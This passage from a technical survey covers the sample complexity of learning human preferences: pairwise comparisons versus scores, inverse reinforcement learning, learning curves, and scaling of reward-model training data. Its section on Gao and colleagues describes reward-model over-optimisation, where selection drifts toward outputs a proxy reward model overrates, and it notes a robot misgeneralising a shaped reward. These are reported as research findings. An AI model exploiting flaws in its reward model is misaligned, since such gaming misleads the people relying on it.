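A larger *N* therefore helps most when labelled pairs are scarce. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2. In simulations with 131,072 pairs, *N* = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than *N* = 8.

The saving in human effort is less clear. A reward model did the labelling in the UltraFeedback experiment. The paper says that a person could find the best of *N* outputs in log₂ N comparisons, but a knockout tournament takes log₂ N rounds and N − 1 comparisons. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed for the simple pairs. A larger *N* saves effort only if people can pick out the best output at a glance, as they sometimes can with images.

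### Scores instead of comparisons

Developers could instead ask for a numerical score for each output. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) claim in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that scores reduce the number of observations needed by a factor of order *K* log *K*, where *K* is the number of outputs per prompt. They give a factor of about 24 for eight outputs.

Their argument is that *K* scores are enough to rank *K* outputs, while comparisons between random pairs take on the order of K² log K. This is correct for random pairs. Two outputs that are next to each other in the ranking can be put in order only by comparing them directly, and it takes a long time to draw every such pair by chance. But nobody has to choose pairs at random. Without errors, ranking eight outputs takes these numbers of answers:

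| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Score each output once | 8 |
| Sort them, choosing each comparison in light of earlier answers | 16 at most |
| Compare every pair once | 28 |
| Compare random pairs, with repeats, until the ranking is certain | 73 on average |

Sorting takes only on the order of K log K comparisons, which reduces the advantage of scores to a factor of order log K. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix but reply that sorting requires immediate and reliable answers, while developers usually collect comparisons in batches. A batch can still include each pair exactly once. A reward model with a limited number of weights also doesn't need a complete ranking for every prompt, because what it learns from one prompt applies to others.

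With noise, the result depends on how accurate the scores are. When Mohsin and colleagues' judge, a language model, scored the same output repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two outputs truly differ by 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed, one score for each puts them in the right order 79% of the time. Reaching 95% takes five scores for each output, or ten in total. A judge that compared the two directly with 79% accuracy would need seven comparisons. Each score can be reused in many pairs, but people often find it harder to give consistent scores than to say which of two outputs they prefer.

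### What errors reveal

Perfectly reliable comparisons would show only the order of the outputs, as with a shopper's choices among outcomes without risk. But with noisy comparisons, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives utility gaps of 0.4 and 2, so B is much closer to A than to C.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* points out that when best-of-*N* data contain no errors, so that the preferred output always has the higher true reward, widening the gaps between fitted rewards always improves the fit. The fitted rewards then grow without bound unless the hypothesis class limits them, and their sizes reflect that limit and the training procedure rather than anyone's strength of preference.

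Error rates measure strength of preference only if the noise model is right. It may be wrong if, for example, an annotator finds two outputs incomparable because one is safer and the other more useful. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to cover such cases. Even a correct model of errors doesn't show how people would choose between gambles, because someone might rarely confuse two outputs and still care little which one she gets.

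### Learning from decisions under uncertainty

Even if a person makes no errors, her choices can also reveal how strong her preferences are when she has to act before knowing the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of *c*, which the observer wants to learn, and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − *c*.

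If a patient has a heart attack with probability *q*, treatment has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. The doctor does best to treat exactly when *q* is at least *c*. Her decisions therefore switch at a threshold, like the coffee drinker's purchases. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who knows *q* for each patient can learn *c* to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

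ln(2/δ)/(p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common patients with *q* close to *c* are. If every value of *q* is equally common, p_c is 1, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 74 decisions, the same as for the coffee drinker. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it gives 738. No method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

When test results always determine the diagnosis, *q* is always 0 or 1. Every doctor then treats the sick patients and sends the others home, whatever her value of *c*, so we cannot learn *c* from any number of decisions.

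The result doesn't require the doctor to use all the evidence. If the observer knows that she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same formula gives a sufficient number of observed choices, with *q* calculated from those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which evidence she uses, the sufficient number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires further assumptions.

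All these results assume that the doctor judges the probabilities correctly. A doctor who overestimates the risk of a heart attack may treat exactly the same patients as one who judges it correctly but is more afraid of missing a case. An observer who saw only their decisions could not tell the two doctors apart.

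## Learning from behaviour that unfolds over time

The emergency doctor's decision about one patient doesn't affect the next, but many actions matter mainly because of what they lead to, as when someone walks to a bus stop to get to work. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's actions in a sequence of situations to infer a reward function, which gives the utility of each step.

Suppose a courier rides between her home, a bakery and a café. These three places are the states, and her actions in each state are the rides to the other two. Her policy is the rule that gives her action in each state. The horizon is the number of actions that count. The courier has no fixed horizon, but her shift has a 50% chance of ending after each ride, so a dollar she would earn one ride later is worth 50 cents now. Her discount factor, written γ, is therefore 0.5.

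A woman delivering bread earns $3 for each ride from the bakery to the café and nothing for other rides. Her best policy is to ride from home to the bakery, from the bakery to the café, and from the café back to the bakery. An observer learns this policy perfectly but never sees what she earns.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The policy doesn't reveal her pay. A reward of zero for every ride fits it, because every policy is then equally good. A payment of $300 per delivery fits as well as $3. So do the last two columns of this table:

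| Ride | Actual pay | Pay for each usual ride | Shaped pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to bakery | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Home to café | $0 | $0 | −$3 |
| Bakery to café | $3 | $1 | $0 |
| Bakery to home | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Café to bakery | $0 | $1 | $6 |
| Café to home | $0 | $0 | $6 |

The shaped pay, which gives her nothing for delivering bread and $6 for leaving the café, comes from a method called potential shaping. We give each state any number Φ, its potential, and add γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each move. Here the café has a potential of −6 and the other places have zero, so the shaping subtracts $3 from the pay for every ride to the café and adds $6 to the pay for every ride away from it.

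If she passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on where she starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of all policies by the same amount, and the best one stays the best. From home, for instance, riding first to the bakery is worth $2 and riding first to the café is worth $1, with either the actual or the shaped pay. (With a fixed horizon, the final potential doesn't cancel, so it must be the same in every final state.)

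Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that rescaling and potential shaping are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit the observed policy, one that maximises that policy's advantage over the alternatives. This excludes the all-zero reward, but the chosen reward may still differ from the person's own.

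A robot may not need to learn the courier's true reward to do her job as well as she does. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward.

The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks turn the road from the café to the bakery into a loop that leads back to the café. The courier would go via her home instead, but a robot that had learned to expect $6 for taking that road would ride the loop forever. The shaping theorem doesn't cover this case, because the rewards it adds depend on the state actually reached, while the robot has attached them to the choice of road.

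### Estimating every reward that fits

A learner can estimate the whole set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal, called the feasible set, instead of picking one reward. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli determined how many samples this takes, up to constant and logarithmic factors, in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They consider rewards that lie between −1 and 1 and can differ from step to step. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set at every state, action and step, and vice versa.

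For each sample, the learner gives a simulator a state, an action and a step, and the simulator returns a random next state. The main theorems assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so it uses queries only to learn where actions lead. It needs to know this because a reward fits only if no other action would have led to something better. An action the expert never takes might make a good state slightly more likely, and detecting a small difference in probability takes on the order of 1/ε² queries.

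For *S* states, *A* actions and a horizon of *H*, some problems require an average of at least

(H³SA/(1024ε²)) · (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

queries, provided that *S* is at least 9, *A* at least 2, *H* at least 12 and δ at most 1/32. Querying every combination equally often is enough after

(8H³SA/ε²) · (ln(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)C)

queries, where *C* grows only logarithmically. With ten states, two actions, twelve steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 12,700 queries and the upper bound about 4 billion. If each action has the same effects at every step, the bounds fall to about 2,100 and 300 million. The formulas agree on how the number grows, but the constants leave a huge range for any particular problem.

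An observer who doesn't know the expert's policy also has to see what the expert does. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that learning the feasible set can require at least one observation of the expert in every state, even when the reward has a single unknown number. Suppose the coffee drinker chooses a free cup of coffee or tea at each of a million stalls, and the only unknown is how much more she values coffee, which is the same at every stall. If she takes coffee at every stall, any value of zero or more fits, but if she takes tea at just one, only zero fits. An observer who has seen her take coffee at all but one stall can't tell which set is right.

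This is much stricter than a PAC guarantee for predictions, under which one odd stall in a million would hardly matter. Lazzati and colleagues relax it by measuring how much the expert would lose, according to a candidate reward, by following her own policy instead of the best one. If she eats a muffin when she could have had cake, the feasible set excludes both a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, and a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake. By their measure, the first is nearly compatible with her choice and the second is not.

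With this softer target, the number of states no longer matters if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in *d* known features. Exploring the environment then takes on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, ignoring other logarithms. For a single candidate reward, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 840 demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's average reward per step to within 0.1 with 97% confidence, however many states there are.

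Extra demonstrators, even imperfect ones, can narrow the feasible set if the observer knows a limit on how far each falls short of the best policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove that the set shrinks if a new demonstrator spends enough time in situations nobody else has visited and the limit on her shortfall is small enough. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that estimating the set takes more samples when such demonstrators are added to an optimal one.

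### Known noise and a second discount factor

Mistakes can reveal more about the reward, as they do in pairwise comparisons. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ). Here *Q* is the value of the action, including everything that follows, and λ is a known noise level. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to Q/λ. A long enough record then gives the exact differences between the action values in each state.

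For the courier, this rules out the all-zero reward, the $300 delivery fee and the pay for each usual ride. It doesn't rule out potential shaping, which leaves the gaps unchanged. Each of the six rides has an unknown reward, but the record gives only one independent probability for each of the three states, so three numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues prove that in general one number per state remains free.

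They also prove that observing the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can remove this freedom and determine the reward up to an added constant. On the courier's map, any two different discount factors are enough. Suppose λ is $1. With a discount factor of 0.5, both the actual and the shaped pay imply that she leaves home for the bakery 71% of the time. If her shifts become longer, the predictions differ:

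| Discount factor | Actual pay | Shaped pay | Departures needed to tell them apart with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 71% | no number is enough |
| 0.6 | 74% | 66% | about 380 |
| 0.9 | 79% | 53% | about 32 |

Two environments that barely differ may also determine the reward in theory but require very many demonstrations in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures the difference by an angle between the environments' transition laws, and shows that a larger angle makes the learned reward transfer better to a new environment.

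An observer with only one environment can still use a convention to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose one with a least-squares rule and bound the error in estimating it from a single long demonstration, where each step is one sample. More steps bring the estimate closer to the selected reward, which may not be the demonstrator's own.

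### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

When demonstrations are hard to collect but environments are easy to change, the learner can choose which environments to see demonstrations in. A robotics lab, for example, can vary the weight of an object before asking a skilled operator to move it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting, assuming that the demonstrator's noise level is known and that the reward is linear in known features. The learner first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it is least certain of.

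Here each sample is a whole demonstration. After the first phase, the utility lost by acting on the learned reward shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, ignoring logarithms, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes about twice as many demonstrations. Halving the error in the reward would take four times as many, but a noisy decision-maker loses utility only in proportion to the square of a small error. An environment outside the available set may bring a further loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it depends on parts of the reward that demonstrations in the available environments cannot reveal.

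Villin and colleagues tried the method on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares. A version that skipped the first phase, and so has no guarantee, did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls block every goal. In these mazes the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that she is indifferent between the squares she can reach.

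In another experiment, they learned from 100 demonstrations in ten randomly generated environments and tested the results in 1,000 new ones. When the ten environments differed to varying degrees, the worst-case loss was 0.126 for the active method without the first phase and 0.196 for cycling. Learning a reward from only one environment gave a loss of 0.244, worse than the 0.200 from copying the demonstrator's actions there.

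### Afriat's test for a radar

All these methods assume that the demonstrator is pursuing some reward, perhaps with errors of a known kind. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) first tests this assumption, using Afriat's theorem. The main example is a drone that changes its movements to probe an enemy radar and observes how the radar responds. The probe corresponds to the prices in Afriat's theorem, and the response corresponds to the bundle. For 100 probes, the test is a linear programme with 200 unknowns and about 10,000 inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly.

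If the responses pass, the method recovers a set of ordinal utility functions rather than a single one. Its basic form assumes that utility rises with every component of the response, that the radar faces a known linear budget constraint, and that the observer measures probes and responses exactly. Krishnamurthy also covers nonlinear budgets and noisy measurements.

Krishnamurthy says the approach generalises classical IRL, partly because it doesn't assume utility maximisation and isn't limited to a finite set of actions. But the basic test treats each response as a separate choice with no effect on later options. The courier earns nothing for riding from home to the bakery and does it only for the delivery that follows, so explaining that ride requires a model of where each action leads.

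## Checking the estimate against measured learning curves

Theoretical estimates of how many observations a learner needs often span a wide range. An analyst who already has some data can narrow that range by measuring a learning curve, a plot of the learner's error against the number of observations.

### Reading the slope

To draw a learning curve, the analyst sets some cases aside for testing, trains the learner from scratch on larger and larger subsets of the rest, and measures the test error each time. The test cases should come from people or prompts that don't appear in the training data. Otherwise the learner can score well by memorising one person's habits. Small subsets vary a lot, so averaging the test error over several random ones helps.

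The theory gives a slope to compare with. If the hypothesis class contains the person's rule, the error should shrink at least in proportion to 1/n, where *n* is the number of observations. In the agnostic setting, the error above that of the best rule in the class should shrink at least in proportion to 1/√n. On logarithmic axes these are straight lines with slopes of −1 and −½. The analyst has to estimate the best rule's error, which acts as a floor. Here is an invented example:

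| Comparisons | Test error | Error above a floor of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 25% | 5% |
| 16,000 | 22.5% | 2.5% |

If the floor is 20%, the error above it halves each time the data quadruple, as the agnostic theory predicts. If the floor is assumed to be zero, the slope is only −0.1, which would imply that enough data could remove all the error. Three points aren't enough to determine the floor, because a curve with an adjustable floor, slope and height can usually pass through all of them.

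*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) measured a learning curve for language models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The models were trained on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, and scored by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the predicted probability of the choice a person actually made. As the data doubled four times, from a sixteenth of the data to all of it, a 14-billion-parameter model's log loss fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

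If a model with *d* parameters contains the true rule, its log loss exceeds the minimum by about d/(2n), so the gain should halve with each doubling of n. Here the gain fell by only about a fifth each time, so the excess shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3). If that pattern continued, all further doublings together would improve the log loss by only about 0.03. Four gains are few to extrapolate from, but they support Oh and Gobet's conclusion that more participants of the same kind would add little.

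Adding more kinds of experiment might improve predictions much more than adding participants. Oh and Gobet's curve measures only the value of extra participants, because each of their subsets included all 160 experiments. Eight of their models had similar log losses for new participants in those experiments (0.509 to 0.537), but higher and more varied losses on 18 experiments from outside the collection (0.788 to 1.033).

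A learning curve describes one learner on one distribution of cases, whereas sample complexity concerns the best learner on the worst distribution. An error far below a theoretical guarantee is therefore consistent with it. An error well above the guarantee means that some assumption is false, often the assumption that the class contains the person's rule. A flat curve may mean that the person chooses partly at random, the class is too narrow, or the training method is poor.

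### How consistent real choosers are

Whether to expect the realisable or the agnostic slope depends partly on how consistent people are. Economists often measure consistency with an index that Afriat proposed in 1972. They shrink all of a shopper's budgets by the same proportion until her contradictions disappear, and her score is the fraction of each budget that remains. Suppose she spends $12 on six ounces of coffee when six ounces of tea would have cost $10.80, and later spends $12 on six ounces of tea when the coffee would have cost $6. Shrinking her budgets to just under 90% makes the tea unaffordable on the first day and removes the contradiction, so her score is 0.9.

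*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large experiment testing how consistent people's choices are with maximising some utility function. Scores varied markedly within and between socioeconomic groups. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, though the study doesn't establish that consistency makes people richer. The results suggest that no single estimate of the number of choices needed will suit everyone. A learning curve averaged over many shoppers can hide people whose choices are much harder to predict.

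High consistency in household data may mean little if almost any purchases would pass the test. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) correct for this with Reinhard Selten's measure, which is the share of real households that pass a test minus the share of all possible purchase records that would pass it. Since 99.96% of Crawford and Tian's random purchase records passed GARP, utility maximisation would score only 0.0004 out of 1 on such a test even if every real household passed. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a household panel and found that it can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform.

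### Ten thousand choices between gambles

For choices under risk, researchers have compared the learning curves of several hypothesis classes on the same data. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 pairs. They trained models on up to about 9,000 pairs, tested them on about 1,000 others, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

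Their models are neural networks with different restrictions. One assumes expected utility but can learn any utility function for money. Another adds the central idea of prospect theory, that people treat a 1% chance, for example, as if it were larger or smaller than 1%. A third can use any function of the two gambles. The table gives the share of test pairs for which each model predicts the majority's choice:

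| Model | What it can learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function for money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | The same, plus any weighting of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions and two weightings, blended according to both gambles | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |

The ranking of the models depends on the amount of data. With as few pairs as earlier experiments had, a model that psychologists had designed by hand did better than all the others, including the flexible networks. About 2,500 pairs were enough for a learned utility function to beat every formula that economists had proposed for expected utility, but the unrestricted network needed more. A restricted class has fewer possibilities to rule out, so its error falls quickly but levels off at a higher value. The mixture of theories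 reached nearly the same accuracy as the unrestricted network with less data.

An analyst who compared models on 300 pairs would therefore choose a different model than one who compared them on 9,000. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple.

The unrestricted network also outperformed every model that values each gamble separately. A utility function gives a gamble the same number whatever the alternative is, so no utility function over gambles can match the best predictions for these choices. The accuracies also measure how well the models predict what most people choose. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, only slightly lower than the 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory.

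### Ten million choices from psychology experiments

The Psych-101 data come from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They described 160 experiments in ordinary language and trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict what each participant would do next. The resulting model, Centaur, had a log loss of 0.44 for new participants in the same experiments, compared with 0.58 for Llama before this training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. The typical predicted probability of a person's actual choice was therefore about 64% with Centaur, compared with 57% with the specialised models.

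The training changed only a small set of added parameters, about 105 million, equal to 0.15% of the original model. That is still about ten parameters for each choice in the data. If each counted as a separate unknown, d/ε would give about a billion choices for a 10% error, a hundred times as many as Binz and colleagues had. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much data is needed here.

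Centaur also predicted choices in some new settings. In a three-option task unlike those in its training data, its log loss was 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a specialised model. But Oh and Gobet found that much smaller models could match a 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur on new participants in the old experiments, including a 0.6-billion-parameter model when the researchers trained more added parameters. Larger models mainly helped with new experiments.

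Critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism, and that the same method could fit behaviour that has nothing to do with minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that a system can match human outputs without working as people do. These objections don't make Centaur's predictions less accurate, but they matter more for inferring what people value, because Centaur predicts choices without separating a person's goals from their habits and mistakes.

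Another criticism is that such models exploit patterns in a person's earlier choices and ignore the task. Oh and Gobet cite two 2025 studies, each of four experiments, which found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions or with only past choices as input. When Oh and Gobet replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic text across 27 experiments, their own smaller models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and fell below chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain the accuracy of these models, though Oh and Gobet didn't run this test on Centaur.

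### How reward models improve with more comparisons

The early reference point for reward models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human comparisons were too expensive for the experiment, so Gao et al. used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They kept 10% for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

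Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold was about the same for all sizes, although the paper mentions that other internal results disagreed. To check whether the smaller datasets simply gave too few training steps, they trained on the same data four times. This didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons did.

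They next used the reward models to select outputs. As selection became more intense, the gold score first rose and then fell, because the system increasingly found outputs that the smaller reward model overrated. This is over-optimisation. When the system picks the best of *N* outputs, the gold score follows

x(α − βx),

where *x* measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at x = α/(2β). More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

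Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed a scaling law for the peak score in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain rose linearly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*.

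In their theoretical argument, the rewards of different outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* outputs, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of 2*M* draws exceeds the average by at most about √(2 ln(1 + 2*M*)) standard deviations. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

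Prediction error can fall faster than this. A reward model can become much more accurate while the best output it finds gets only slightly better, because exceptionally good outputs are rare. The independence assumption is also pessimistic, since a real reward model can use what it learns about one output to score similar ones.

The evidence for this exact curve is weaker than it looks from the 99.2%, because a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two curves for the smallest reward model, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger models with error-free labels. They collected 300 comparisons per prompt and added data by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and part of the gain from more data comes from the greater variety of prompts.

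### Where more data stopped helping

By 2025, developers were training reward models on millions of pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The effect of more data depended on the test:

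- Tests with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors or irrelevant answers: the loss fell as a power of the amount of data for all model sizes.
- Tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding: the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest didn't improve on any of them.
- Tests of subjective preference: the loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose, for all sizes.

Wang and colleagues attribute the last result partly to style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. The models were right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer and only 57% when voters preferred the shorter one. More data reduced this bias, but some subjective tests reward long answers, so a less biased model can score worse on them.

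WorldPM also shows the risk of extrapolating a smooth curve. The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, a change that could not have been predicted by extrapolating the earlier part of the curve.

Label quality can matter more than quantity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking. In an earlier version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on their initial reward model. But an eight-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

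Human checking accounted for much of the improvement. In one experiment, the starting model averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. When annotators also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and help from AI systems, their labels raised it to 74.2. Using language models alone to check labels added 0.1 points.

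In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) kept all their pairs but learned how much weight to give each one. The pairs were 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the weights were learned from another 6,796 carefully labelled comparisons. On science, mathematics and coding questions, weighting reduced a small reward model's log loss by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted loss was therefore about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, so by this measure the model had learned almost nothing useful about these questions from the unweighted preferences.

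An easier task needs less data. *CDRRM* (2026) trains a judge that receives a list of explicit criteria for each comparison. The judge's accuracy rose between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. The task is easier because the criteria supply much of what the judge would otherwise have to learn from people's choices.

Even a good accuracy curve may not identify the most useful reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large gold model on a fixed test set. But when the judges were used to train other language models, the gold model usually scored the writing higher if the judge was direct, and peak scores were higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The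 study used a different training method for each kind of judge, so the difference may not be due to reasoning itself.

### Who writes the labels, and how often they agree

Developers' own papers describe very different sources of preference data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports 150,000 manually labelled examples, in each of which people ranked three outputs. The table compares this with the other datasets:

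| Source | Amount | Who made the choices |
|---|---|---|
| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | 150,000 rankings of three outputs | Human annotators |
| Driss and colleagues | 155,577 pairs | Arena users, with a second set of labels from Gemini 3 Flash |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 million pairs | StackExchange voters |
| Liu and colleagues | 26 million pairs after checking | A mix of existing labels, human annotators and AI judges |

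The distinction between human and AI labels isn't always clear. Liu and colleagues count a label as human if a person made the final decision, even with help from a language model. In the later stage of their process, which covered most of the pairs, AI systems did all the checking, guided by human-labelled examples. Driss and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of human and Gemini labels worked better than either alone.

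People don't always agree with each other's choices or repeat their own. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons between chatbot answers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

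These rates limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose each label matches a settled preference with probability *p*, and errors in different labels are independent. Two labels for the same comparison then agree with probability A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. Even a perfect reward model would agree with a new label only with probability *p*. Random errors also increase the number of comparisons needed by a factor of order 1/(2p − 1)², which equals 1/(2A − 1).

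| Agreement between two labels | Highest measurable accuracy | Increase in comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 1.7 times |
| 68% | 80% | 2.8 times |
| 56% | 67% | 8.3 times |

The calculation ignores ties and assumes that every pair is equally hard. If some pairs are harder than others, the same agreement rate implies a lower ceiling. If labels are right 80% of the time, a reward model that identifies the settled preference in 90% of pairs would match only 74% of the labels.

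AI judges are more consistent than people. In *TaP*, different language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. This makes their labels easier to learn, but the models may be making the same mistakes. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of stories, and one of their smaller judges agreed with the gold model on 83%. If the smaller judge's disagreements with the gold model were independent of the gold model's disagreements with the votes, the smaller judge would agree with the votes on only 69% of pairs. A learning curve based on AI labels measures how well a model learns the AI judge's preferences, so it can overstate how well the model has learned people's preferences.

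### Comparing the theoretical count with the data in use

Suppose a developer wants to learn a linear reward with a 10% error on 4,096 features, which is how many numbers an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model computes just before its final layer. Liu and colleagues' best reward model is built on such a model. If the labels contain no errors, the formula d/ε gives about 41,000 comparisons. The agnostic formula, d/ε², gives about 410,000. Both figures leave out constants. With random label errors and the agreement rates in the last table, the count would be between about 68,000 and 341,000.

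Several real datasets are in this range. Gao and colleagues trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, Driss and colleagues had 155,577, and Liu and colleagues outperformed earlier open reward models with about 290,000. These sizes are consistent with the theory, but do not confirm it.

One reason the theory might be roughly right is that pretraining gives the reward model useful features before it is trained on any comparisons. A pretrained language model may already represent whether an answer is polite, relevant or correct. The reward model then mainly has to learn from the comparisons how much people care about each quality.

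Pretraining may also make the effective dimension much smaller than 4,096. Features that hardly vary between outputs have little effect on predictions, so the learner doesn't need to know their weights precisely. If feature *i* has variance v_i and the training method penalises large weights with strength λ, the effective dimension is

v₁/(v₁ + λ) + v₂/(v₂ + λ) + … + v_d/(v_d + λ).

A feature adds almost one to the effective dimension if its variance is far above λ, and almost zero if its variance is far below λ. If the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and λ is 0.0001, the 4,096 features have an effective dimension of about 154. The two formulas would then give 1,540 and 15,400 comparisons instead of 41,000 and 410,000.

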